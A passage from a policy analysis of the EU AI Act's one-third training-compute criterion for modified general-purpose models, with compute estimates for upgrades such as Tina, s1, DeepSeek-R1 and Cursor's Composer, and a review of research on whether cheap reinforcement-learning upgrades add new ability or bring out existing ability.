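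Many modifiers upload only an adapter, but the guidelines' rules on modifiers do not mention adapters. More generally, *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that the Commission never clearly defined what an AI model is. As a result, it is uncertain whether the rules cover some modified models.

One can reasonably argue that an adapter is not a general-purpose AI model, because without the original parameters it cannot produce any text, let alone perform a wide range of tasks. On this view, the modified model is created only on the computer of the user who loads the adapter, and the person who uploaded the adapter has supplied a component.

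The opposite reading, that the duties apply to adapters, seems stronger. The Commission deliberately interprets "model" broadly, because techniques such as distillation and merging make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. The uploader of an adapter has done all the new training, while its users only have to load a file. If adapters were exempt, a modifier could avoid every duty by publishing the matrices B and A instead of the merged W + BA, even though users would end up with the same model. The duties also fit adapters well, since they concern only the modification, which is all an adapter contains.

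The status of adapters matters little for now. It would come up only if a modifier used more than a third of the original model's training compute to train one, and Thinking Machines Lab found that adapters fall behind full fine-tuning when the training set is too large for them. It would matter a great deal if the Commission lowered the threshold far enough to include ordinary reasoning upgrades.

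Keeping the upgraded model in-house does not always avoid the rules. Recital 97 excludes a provider's own model used for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission interprets this to mean that internal use counts as placing the model on the market if either condition is not met. An engineering company that uses an upgraded model to check its own calculations may be exempt, depending on how essential those checks are to what it sells. A bank that uses one to decide on loans very likely affects people's rights. The exclusion does not cover models with systemic risk.

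It is also unclear whether testing a general-purpose model publicly before release triggers the Act's full duties. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) discusses developers who put unreleased models on comparison websites or offer previews to selected customers. The paper is from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. High-risk AI systems have a regulated way to carry out such tests, but CERRE finds no equivalent for general-purpose models.

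### "Substantial modification" is a different rule

Writers often confuse the one-third criterion with a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) of the Act defines. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), for example, calls the criterion "the substantial modification threshold for GPAI models" (GPAI means general-purpose AI). But the definition in Article 3(23) involves no count of operations. It concerns AI systems, meaning complete applications such as hiring software, and applies mainly to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk because of what people use them for.

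A modification of a high-risk system is substantial if it was not foreseen in the system's first official assessment and either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight, or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. Whoever makes such a modification becomes the provider of the modified system, which then needs a new assessment. CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys software for ranking job applicants. The retailer starts using it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it company data and adds analysis of video recordings. These changes are probably substantial unless they were foreseen in the original assessment.

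People can also become providers of a high-risk system without modifying a model. In another of CERRE's examples, a company connects to a general-purpose chat system and writes a prompt that makes it rank job applicants. Under Article 25, the company becomes the provider because it has given the system a high-risk purpose.

The two rules can therefore give opposite results for the same work. Someone who spends $9 on a reasoning upgrade falls far short of the one-third criterion, so they do not become the provider of a model under it. If they put the upgraded model into hiring software, they may become the provider of a high-risk system, with much heavier duties than those for an ordinary model. CERRE includes fine-tuning among the changes that could affect a high-risk system's compliance, and the amount of compute would make no difference. CERRE is open to using numerical thresholds, where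 feasible, to help judge such changes.

The two rules are easy to confuse because they share an origin. The definition of substantial modification, which applies to high-risk systems, builds on the same concept in EU product law that the Blue Guide explains, and the Commission quotes the Blue Guide when it introduces the test for models. The test for high-risk systems is still whether the change creates risks that the first assessment did not cover, but for models the Commission has in practice replaced most of that inquiry with a threshold set as a fraction of the original model's training compute.

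### The position in December 2026

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. They do provide some certainty, because the Commission bases its enforcement on them. In July 2025 the Commission approved the content of a draft, as document C(2025) 5045. It reportedly adopted the guidelines formally in November 2025, as C(2025) 7719. They are available on the Commission's website in all 24 official EU languages.

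Anyone who cites them by paragraph should check which version they have. The July text has three stray paragraph numbers before the rules on modifiers, so the one-third criterion is in paragraph 63, although the document's cross-references point to paragraph 60. A renumbered version would presumably have it in paragraph 60.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For an open-weight model, withdrawal would stop only further official distribution. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August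 2027 to comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. Mätzler writes that the AI Office now expects providers to have checked whether the criteria apply to them and to have drafted their documentation, and that it asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions. The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other providers' models.

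The largest amendment of the Act so far did not change the rules for those who modify models. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, has been in force since 27 July. It did not amend the definition of substantial modification or Articles 51 to 55, which classify models with systemic risk and set out the duties of model providers. It mainly affects modifiers by delaying the requirements for high-risk systems, which will now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The stricter consequences of a substantial modification are therefore still at least a year away.

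A few smaller changes affect people who modify models for use in high-risk systems. If someone turns another provider's system into a high-risk one, the amended Article 25 requires the original provider to supply documentation, explain known limitations and give technical access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use. The Parliament and Council also made explicit that suppliers of AI models must agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on what information and help they will give. Free and open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. A modifier who supplies an upgraded model to a maker of hiring software could therefore have duties toward that company without meeting the one-third criterion.

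The new law also gives the AI Office wider powers over some AI systems, which are easy to mistake for new powers over models. The new Article 75a refers to the AI Office's supervision of AI systems, including those whose provider also developed the underlying model. But a guide from an independent information site, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, describes Articles 75a to 75d as allowing fines on providers of general-purpose models. A modifier who became the provider of an upgraded model and built a chatbot on it would generally have to deal with the AI Office about both, while one who stayed below the threshold would normally answer to a national authority for the chatbot.

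## How far below the EU threshold do cheap upgrades fall?

The $9 Tina run used at most about one two-thousandth of the compute needed to meet the one-third criterion, and s1 used an even smaller fraction. The training that turned DeepSeek's V3 model into R1 took only about 5 percent of V3's compute, so an outside company could have done the same work without meeting the criterion. At least one company seems to have met it. Cursor, a coding assistant since renamed Grok Build, runs on Composer models built from Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor says its own training took several times as much compute as Moonshot's.

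| Modification | Original model | Modifier's compute as a share of the original's (criterion: over 33%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tina ($9 version) | Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | under 0.02% |
| s1 | Qwen, 32 billion parameters | under 0.001% |
| NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | about 2%, without supervised training |
| DeepSeek-R1, if an outsider had made it | DeepSeek-V3 | about 5% |
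| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | about 300% |
| Composer 2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | about 570% |

### The criterion in tokens

Since the number of parameters cancels out, someone who fully fine-tunes a model pretrained on 18 trillion tokens can use up to 6 trillion tokens without meeting the criterion. A million reasoning traces of 10,000 tokens each come to 10 billion tokens, so a modifier would have to train on all of them 600 times to reach that limit.

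The limit depends on the training method because methods differ in how many operations they need per parameter and token. The figures for reinforcement learning include the compute used to generate attempts, though it is uncertain whether that compute counts toward the threshold.

| Training method | Operations per parameter and token | Limit as a share of the original tokens | Limit for a model trained on 18 trillion tokens |
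|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning on text | 6 | 33% | 6.0 trillion |
| LoRA on text | 4.1 | 49% | 8.8 trillion |
| Reinforcement learning, all parameters | 8 | 25% | 4.5 trillion |
| Reinforcement learning with LoRA | 6.1 | 33% | 5.9 trillion |

A modifier who uses an adapter can therefore train on about half as many tokens as the original developer did before meeting the criterion.

### Tina and s1

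Tina's line of models goes back to a Qwen model that matches the 1.54-billion-parameter example in the European Commission's annex, so the original compute was about 1.66 × 10^23 FLOP. A third of this is about 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP. (Qwen's developers later gave the model extra training in mathematics, which would raise the limit slightly.)

Wang and colleagues did not count operations, but their chip time sets a ceiling. The $8 of training bought about 8 hours on L40S chips. The annex gives a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second for the H100, a much faster chip. Even if Tina had trained on H100s that never paused, the total would have been

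8 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP

or 0.017 percent of the original compute. A more realistic figure uses the L40S's own peak of about 362 trillion operations per second and 50 percent utilisation. That gives about 5 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times below the limit. At this speed, crossing the line would take about 85,000 chip-hours and cost some $85,000, and the two chips in the experiment would need almost five years. All the training in the April 2025 version of the paper cost $396, and even that comes to at most 2.5 percent of the limit.

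s1 started from a Qwen model about twenty times as large, also pretrained on 18 trillion tokens. The original compute was about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and a third of that is about 1.2 × 10^24. The 7 hours of H100 time come to at most 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, some 46,000 times less. Training on all 59,029 traces instead of the best 1,000 took 394 chip-hours, which is still only 0.04 percent of the original compute.

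### Upgrading a very large model

A bigger budget doesn't bring a modifier much closer to the threshold if the original model is bigger too. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. The threshold for modifying it is a third of that, about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk.

In 2025 NVIDIA turned this model into Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a reasoning model. According to NVIDIA's technical report, the company cut the network down to 253 billion parameters, then trained it on 153 billion tokens to recover the lost performance. This training took about 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.6 percent of Meta's total. After supervised training on reasoning traces, NVIDIA ran reinforcement learning for about 140,000 H100 hours. At the annex's peak speed, this comes to 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1.3 percent.

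These figures leave out the supervised training, which used about 33 million examples, and the search for the smaller design. The missing work is very unlikely to close the gap. NVIDIA would have had to train on nearly 8 trillion more tokens to reach the limit, an average of well over 200,000 tokens per example.

The Nemotron case also shows that counting tokens is a reliable shortcut only if the modifier keeps the number of parameters the same, because otherwise the parameters don't cancel out. Someone fully fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B would meet the criterion at 5.2 trillion tokens, but someone who first shrinks the model to 253 billion parameters would not meet it until 8.3 trillion.

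### From DeepSeek-V3 to R1

The criterion does not apply to R1, because DeepSeek also made V3. But DeepSeek published V3's parameters, so another company could have downloaded them and done the same training.

DeepSeek reported the chip time for both stages on the same type of chip, the Nvidia H800. V3 took about 2.79 million chip-hours and R1 about 147,000, which DeepSeek priced at $294,000. The upgrade took 5.3 percent of the original chip time, while the outsider would have needed about 930,000 chip-hours to reach the EU threshold of one third. The upgrade's share of operations is probably lower still, since chips usually run further below their peak speed when generating text than when training on it.

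Counting tokens leads to the same answer. DeepSeek's main reinforcement learning run produced about 5.3 million attempts. The real total must have been lower, but even if every attempt had reached the longest length DeepSeek ever allowed, about 65,500 tokens, the run would have produced about 350 billion tokens, or 2.4 percent of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train V3.

An outsider could have made one of the most influential reasoning models of 2025 with less than a sixth of the compute in the EU threshold.

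### A modification that probably crossed the line

Cursor released Composer 2, a model for software engineering, in March 2026. The announcement did not mention that the model was built on another company's, Dataconomy reported. Users then noticed references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), and Cursor confirmed the connection. Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot described Cursor's contribution as continued pretraining and "high-compute RL [reinforcement learning] training".

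If Moonshot used a quarter of the compute, Cursor used three times as much as Moonshot, or nine times the EU threshold. Composer 2.5 starts from the same version of Kimi, and Cursor's *Composer* page attributes 85 percent of its compute to Cursor's own training. That training used 5.7 times Moonshot's compute, or 17 times the threshold.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) makes these proportions believable. Cursor first continued pretraining on a large collection of text, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning to train all the model's parameters on coding tasks, including long jobs with many steps, in simulated versions of its customers' working sessions. The training ran on chips in three regions.

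Cursor hasn't defined what its published percentages include, so they might cover text generation, abandoned runs or other work that the Commission would leave out. But Composer 2 would meet the criterion if just over a ninth of Cursor's compute counted, and Composer 2.5 would need only a little over a seventeenth. An error large enough to change the answer seems unlikely.

Cursor could also argue that Composer is not a general-purpose model, because Cursor specialized it entirely in coding. But Composer seems a poor fit for the European Commission's exception for narrow models. Composer still produces ordinary language, the Commission counts code as text, and Cursor lists answering questions and writing plans among the model's uses.

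A rough estimate suggests that Composer 2 may also be presumed to have systemic risk under the Act, if Cursor counts as its provider. Moonshot reported training Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens and K2.5 on about 15 trillion more. With 32 billion parameters active for each token, this comes to about 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the 10^25 threshold. Cursor's own training, at three times that amount, would be about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

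### What counts as training compute

The annex to the guidelines defines training compute in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, the European Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For a model with systemic risk, or when deciding whether a model has systemic risk, it counts cumulative compute, which in principle means all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

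| Computation | Direct count | Cumulative count |
|---|---|---|
| Training passes that change the parameters | yes | yes |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private, including discarded samples | probably not | yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | no | no |
| Training a teacher model | no | no |
| Training a separate model that scores answers | no | no |
| Evaluations and safety tests | no | no |
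| Failed experiments that only taught the developers something | no | no |

The Commission lists the exclusions under the cumulative count, but there is even less reason to include these items in the narrower one.

The rules on synthetic data and teacher models cover much of what makes supervised reasoning upgrades possible. For s1, Google's Gemini model wrote 59,029 reasoning traces, and the s1 team trained on 1,000 of them. The compute used to train Gemini never counts toward a cumulative total. The compute used to write the traces, including the discarded ones, would count if the team had kept them private, but it can be left out because the team published its data. Even if it counted, the amount would be small. If Gemini used a trillion parameters for each token and wrote 10,000 tokens per trace, the traces would have taken about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.03 percent of the original Qwen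 model's training compute.

The same rules make a bigger difference for R1. About 101,000 of its 147,000 chip-hours went into R1-Zero, an earlier model that helped produce training examples for R1, and another 5,000 went into creating data. If R1-Zero counts as a teacher, a direct count leaves 41,000 chip-hours, which is 1.5 percent of V3's total instead of 5.3 percent.

It is harder to say what "directly" means in reinforcement learning. Generating the attempts probably does not count for models without systemic risk, but it does belong in a cumulative total. The annex treats the generation of synthetic data separately from compute that directly contributes to updates. Its method for counting operations also multiplies the number of operations in a full pass by the number of full passes. A full pass consists of a forward and a backward pass, and generation has no backward pass. One can still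 argue that generation contributes directly, because it happens inside the training loop and the model could not learn without the attempts.

The annex also allows modifiers to estimate compute from chip time, but the estimate can depend on how they arrange their hardware. Wang and colleagues used the same two chips to generate attempts and to train, so their chip-hours include both. Cursor generated attempts on separate clusters run by a partner, Fireworks AI. A company with this arrangement could count only the hours of its training cluster.

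If a model is trained on every answer it generates, leaving out generation lowers the total by only about a quarter. The reduction is larger when a modifier generates many answers and trains on a few. In the annex's example, a developer generates 100 answers and keeps 10. If the same model generates the answers and is trained on them, and the answers are equally long, generation takes 100 × 2 = 200 operations per parameter for every 10 × 6 = 60 spent on training. A count that leaves out generation would then include only 23 percent of the total.

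The 30 percent error margin applies to both of the estimates that the criterion compares, so the errors can compound. Suppose a modifier reports a share of exactly one third. If the modification took 30 percent more compute than reported and the original model took 30 percent less, the true share is 62 percent. With both errors reversed, it is 18 percent. The Commission requires a best judgement, so modifiers may not deliberately pick the convenient end of the range. None of the cases in this section is close enough to the threshold for the margin to matter.

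It is less clear which definition applies when the original model has systemic risk, as in NVIDIA's case. The Commission uses the cumulative count for models with systemic risk, but the modifier's version enters that class only once the modifier has become its provider, and the count is meant to determine whether that has happened. Using the cumulative count for both the original model and the modification would at least make the two figures comparable.

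### Modifications of modified models

DeepSeek had made Tina's starting model by modifying a Qwen model. The European Commission's criterion refers to the compute of "the original model", but its rules on modifiers do not specify whether that means the first model in such a chain or the one the modifier downloaded.

For Tina, the choice between the downloaded model and the first model hardly matters, because their training compute is almost the same as long as the figure for the downloaded model includes the pretraining it inherited. DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples. Even if each had been 32,768 tokens long and DeepSeek had trained on them three times, that would be 79 billion tokens, or 0.4 percent of the 18 trillion used in pretraining.

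The compute counted for Tina's starting model should include the pretraining inherited from the Qwen model as well as DeepSeek's own training. Counting only DeepSeek's training would make Tina's limit a third of at most 79 billion tokens. That is more than 200 times lower than the limit for someone who modified the Qwen model directly, even though the two starting models have the same size and pretraining. The annex also supports including inherited compute, because when a developer starts from existing weights, the Commission adds the compute that produced them to the cumulative total.

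Under this reading, however, each modification raises the limit for the next one. Suppose every modifier in a chain uses just under a third of the compute already in the model they download. After n modifications the total approaches

original compute × (4/3)^n

Three modifications multiply the original compute by almost 2.4, and eight multiply it by 10. A model that took just over 10^24 FLOP to train could therefore pass 10^25 after eight modifications without any modifier meeting the criterion.

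Independent modifications probably do not count together toward the threshold, because recital 109 limits a modifier's duties to their own modification. Adding them up and comparing the sum with the first model might make the second modifier in the chain a provider mainly because of somebody else's work.

The case for adding upgrades together is much stronger when the same company makes all of them. Cursor trains Composer continuously on its users' reactions and releases improved versions several times a day. If a modifier could count each update separately, its total could exceed any limit without a single update doing so. It would make sense to treat the updates as parts of one modification, much as the Commission treats an original provider's later training as part of one model. The AI Office has since published further answers on modified models. These link obligations to the level of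 modification and to operational control over the result, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a summary from a project on digital governance. A test based on operational control would also support treating one company's updates as a single modification.

A modifier can also merge two fine-tuned models by averaging their parameters, which takes only a few operations per parameter. Under the annex, the cumulative total includes the compute used to train both models. If the same rule applied to the one-third criterion, a person who merged two models of similar size might become a provider after a few minutes' work. If only the averaging counted, no merge could meet the criterion.

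### Staying just below the line

People near a fixed limit have a reason to arrange their work to stay under it. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) use the term "avoision" for conduct that obeys the letter of a law, defeats its purpose and saves money. In one of their examples, Chrysler imported a vehicle as a passenger car to avoid a tax on light trucks, then removed the rear seats so that it would count as a light truck under less demanding environmental rules. Writing before the Commission published the one-third criterion, they found little documented avoision of the AI Act, but they consider the Act's categories of models and companies a likely target.

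A modifier close to the limit would have several legal ways to reduce the count. It could train an adapter, which cuts the operations by about a third, or generate more answers and train on fewer of them. It could also divide the training among separate companies, although the Commission might treat companies under common control as one. Distillation would probably be the most effective method. A company could spend most of its compute on a strong teacher that it never releases, then train an open-weight model on the teacher's traces. Only the last step would count as the modification, even if most of the new ability came from the teacher. Many developers already distill models because it is cheap and effective, so it would be hard to prove that any of them did it to avoid the rules.

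How much a modifier gains by staying below the threshold depends on the original model. If that model has no systemic risk, someone who releases an open-source modification would save little more than the work of writing a copyright policy and a data summary. If it has systemic risk, the duties are much heavier, but the threshold is at least 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Reaching it takes about 1.9 million H100-hours at 50 percent utilisation, which costs more than $5 million at $3 per chip-hour. Yew and colleagues cite estimates of up to €400,000 for bringing some AI systems and models into compliance. That is small compared with the training budget, though systemic-risk duties could well cost more. For now, few modifiers have both the budget to reach this threshold and a strong reason to avoid it. Tina and s1 could have been trained with thousands of times more compute without reaching the threshold,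 while Cursor would have had to cut its training compute for Composer 2 to about a ninth to stay below it.

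## Do cheap upgrades add ability or bring out what was there?

Cheap upgrades that use reinforcement learning on ordinary mathematics mostly bring out ability the original model already had. Given enough attempts, the original models solve about as many problems as the upgraded ones, and sometimes more. But training can also add ability. Some models have learned to solve problems they had failed hundreds of times, either because a stronger model supplied a few solutions or because the training rewarded partial progress.

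The difference matters for the European Commission's compute test. If an upgrade only brings out an ability that the model already had but did not show by default (researchers call this elicitation), the compute used to train the original model still indicates what the upgraded one can do, and the original provider could have found the ability by testing. Neither is true if the upgrade adds ability.

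Comparing a model's scores before and after an upgrade cannot show whether the upgrade added an ability or brought out one the model already had. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a model with a hidden ability can get the same score before training as a model without it. Researchers therefore look at what the original model can do when given many attempts, or at how little the training had to change.

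### Counting attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 5% of single attempts will solve it at least once in 64 attempts about 96% of the time, since 0.95^64 is about 0.04. If training raises the single-attempt rate to 50%, the model becomes ten times as likely to succeed in one attempt, but only about four percentage points more likely to succeed at least once in 64. If the original model could never solve the problem, the gap would remain however many attempts it had. So if training only elicits ability the model already had, the scores of the original and trained models should converge as the number of attempts, k, grows.

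In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better when given one attempt, but the originals overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of quantitative problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. Reinforcement learning makes successful solutions more probable and others less probable, and some of those others may be the only ones the model had for certain problems.

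Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found much the same with newer Qwen models and 120 problems from four years of AIME, the mathematics competition used to test Tina and s1:

| Attempts | 4 billion parameters: original → trained | 8 billion parameters: original → trained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% → 19.8% | 19.8% → 28.3% |
| 16 | 31.0% → 39.4% | 38.6% → 50.1% |
| 64 | 43.3% → 51.9% | 50.2% → 57.4% |
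| 128 | 52.5% → 57.1% | 58.1% → 60.6% |
| 256 | 61.6% → 61.4% | 68.3% → 66.8% |

One objection is that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by guessing. Each AIME problem has 1,000 possible answers, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Guessing also favors the original models, because their answers vary more. In 16 attempts, the 4-billion-parameter model gave an average of 9.4 different answers before training and 8.0 afterwards.

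Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the models' reasoning on problems they rarely solved. On school-level word problems, the original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 it got right, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the original model had one for 5 of 6 (leaving out one unclear case) and the trained model for 4 of 6. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a solution has to pass every test and guessing hardly ever works. Guessing probably inflates the AIME scores at 256 attempts, but it does not explain the overall result.

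Two smaller experiments from 2026 compared results on individual problems. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) took 29 word problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report on practical lessons from reinforcement learning, the original model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19. The trained model solved none of the 10 that the original had failed. The researchers cancelled a planned longer run, though they caution that 30 problems are too few to generalize from.

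### How little has to change

The small size of some upgrades is also evidence of elicitation, and it does not depend on counting attempts. The 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained take up no more space than 26 letters of text. That is too little space to write down even one method of solving equations, so the upgraded model must draw almost all of its mathematics from the original. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because supervised training makes the model reproduce every detail of a worked solution, relevant or not.

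Zhang, Lu and colleagues examined how training changed the model's text. They let the original 4-billion-parameter model write each solution, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions affected about 4% of tokens and produced 90.5% of the gain. Making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained one always did, produced 35% of the gain. The trained model also used "Wait" often, but inserting it by a fixed rule lowered accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. Training had apparently taught the model the small but real skill of judging when a pause or a check was useful.

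Wang and colleagues suggest that Tina's adapters mainly learn the format of reasoning and leave the model's knowledge unchanged. In most of their runs, the best saved copy came shortly before the measures of format and length became unstable, while the reward for correct answers showed no similar turning point. They also trained one version by rewarding only features such as the right layout and visible reasoning steps, not correct answers. It averaged 50.56 over the six tests, compared with 49.45 for the version that also had the accuracy reward, but took 850 training steps instead of 500. A reward that doesn't depend on correct answers can hardly teach new mathematics. Each score comes from the best of several saved copies, though, so the one-point difference between them means little.

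Some of the measured improvement may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. Du and colleagues marked each answer twice, once requiring the prescribed format and once ignoring it. After a short training run on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the strict score rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, while the lenient score changed much less. Most of the gain came from putting answers where the marking program could find them. A further 2,000 steps raised the lenient score from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training did improve the reasoning as well.

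Bringing out an existing ability does not always require training. *NeuReasoner* (2026) describes a method that guides a model through each step of its reasoning without changing any parameters. In several fields, models guided this way matched or beat models with a trained thinking mode. The method worked less well on tasks that involve taking risks or handling uncertainty.

### When training adds ability

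Standard reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to learn from, so researchers who want to add ability have to get the model to its first success another way.

In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Sun, Cao and colleagues used partial credit to train a model on puzzles it could not solve at first. They invented a programming language for puzzles based on Manufactoria, an old computer game about sorting robots, so that no model could have seen solutions in pretraining. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. The researchers first rewarded it for each test case its program passed, then only for programs that passed them all. For about 450 training steps, fewer than 1% of its programs passed every test. Then the success rate suddenly climbed, and the final model solved all the test puzzles.

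Adding this new ability also took little compute. The 450 steps, at 768 attempts each, involved about 346,000 attempts. Even if every attempt had been 32,768 tokens long, the training would have used about 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 1 percent of the lower of the Commission's two fallback thresholds (3.3 × 10^22 FLOP). Low training compute therefore doesn't prove that an upgrade only brought out an ability the model already had.

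Sun and colleagues also cite ProRL, which runs reinforcement learning for much longer and on a wide range of tasks. It enabled a model to solve more letter puzzles, a task the original model did poorly on. *What Broke & Why* did not test ProRL and leaves open whether it can add ability where the paper's own method did not.

A stronger model can also supply the first successes. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models in three rounds. In each round, they fine-tuned the model on 20 worked solutions to problems at or just beyond its limit, then applied reinforcement learning. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the upgraded models solved 226 of the 538 problems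 that the originals had not solved, but failed to solve 38 that the originals had.

Some of that gain may still be elicitation. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B scored 20.3% on MATH500 before training, while Zhang, Lu and colleagues measured 76.0% for the plain pretrained version of that model. The model may have failed many problems in the first test because it left answers unfinished or formatted them wrongly.

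Larger collections of traces have a clearer effect. Yue and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the version that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions. DeepSeek's version solved clearly more problems however many attempts each model was given, which suggests that it had learned methods the original lacked. Tina's starting model came from the same DeepSeek project, so DeepSeek's training probably added ability that the $9 run then mostly made more reliable.

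Upgrades like *LIMO* and s1, which used about a thousand traces, are harder to classify. *LIMO* credits its gains to knowledge from pretraining, but its worked solutions came partly from R1, so they could also have introduced new methods. It reports average accuracy per attempt, which can't show which explanation is right.

Imitation can also reduce what a model can do. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. The hardest questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then that person's nationality. Given 64 attempts at each question, the original model could answer 77 of 100. After reinforcement learning on 200 practice questions it could answer 81, but after supervised training on model solutions to the same 200 it could answer only 73. Reinforcement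 learning gained five questions and lost one. If it had no real effect, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in five. The difference between the two trained models is less likely to be due to chance, because nine questions were answerable after reinforcement learning but not after supervised training, and only one was the reverse.

### What the original model contributes

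These results conflict less than they seem to, because the models started with different amounts of relevant pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by pretraining small models from scratch on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning on problems of that length made the models more reliable but did not increase the number they could solve in 128 attempts. Training on problems that needed 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only sometimes, did extend what they could do. Training on much harder problems did not work as well.

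Pretraining also had to include a little of the right material. Reinforcement learning could carry the model's skills over to problems set in a particular kind of story if 1 percent of the pretraining material used that kind of story, but not if only 0.1 percent or none did. On this account, upgrades in mathematics and programming mostly bring out existing ability because developers pretrain their models on so much of both. A 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, similarly argues that the effect depends on how close the original model is to solving the task.

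The same recipe can therefore fail on a weaker model. *LIMO* repeated its training with the same examples on Qwen1.5, an older 32-billion-parameter model with the same design. After training, it scored 10.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 57.1% for the upgraded Qwen2.5. Even before its upgrade, Qwen2.5 had scored 16.5%. *LIMO* attributes the difference to Qwen2.5's better pretraining data, especially in mathematics and code.

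This weakens the legal inference even where an upgrade only brings out abilities the model already had. The number of operations used in pretraining reflects how much text a developer used, but not what the text was about. Two original models with the same training compute could therefore respond very differently to the same $20 upgrade.

### One success in 64 attempts

Someone who can check answers automatically can use an unreliable model. For example, a programmer with a good set of tests can run the original model 64 times and keep a program that passes. The original model is therefore already useful to that programmer for problems it solves in 5% of attempts, though running it can cost up to 64 times as much as a single attempt.

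Most users can't pick the correct answer out of many attempts. A person who asks for a medical dose or a legal deadline gets one answer and may have no way of telling whether it is right. Taking the most common of several answers only partly solves this problem. In the AIME experiment by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, the original 4-billion-parameter model solved 30% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, but its most common answer was right for only 17%. The trained model got 19% right in a single attempt and 26% when its most common answer was used.

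Reliability matters even more in long tasks. If a job has ten steps and nobody can correct mistakes along the way, a model that succeeds at each step half the time will finish about one job in 1,000. At 90% per step, it will finish about one in three. So an upgrade that teaches the model nothing new could still make it useful for work it could not do before.

Evidence that cheap upgrades bring out existing abilities does not show that the upgrades are legally unimportant. The test in the Commission's guidelines is whether a modification significantly changes a model's capabilities, regardless of whether those capabilities were hidden in the original. An upgrade that raises a success rate from 5% to 95% could therefore be significant.

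If a cheap upgrade brings out ability the model already had, it is more reasonable to expect the original provider to foresee the result, but only if the provider tests more than the model's first answer. The provider would have to run many attempts and check them all, or try a cheap upgrade itself. Neither test would reveal what a later modifier could add with traces from a teacher model that does not exist yet.

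### Gains that users pay for

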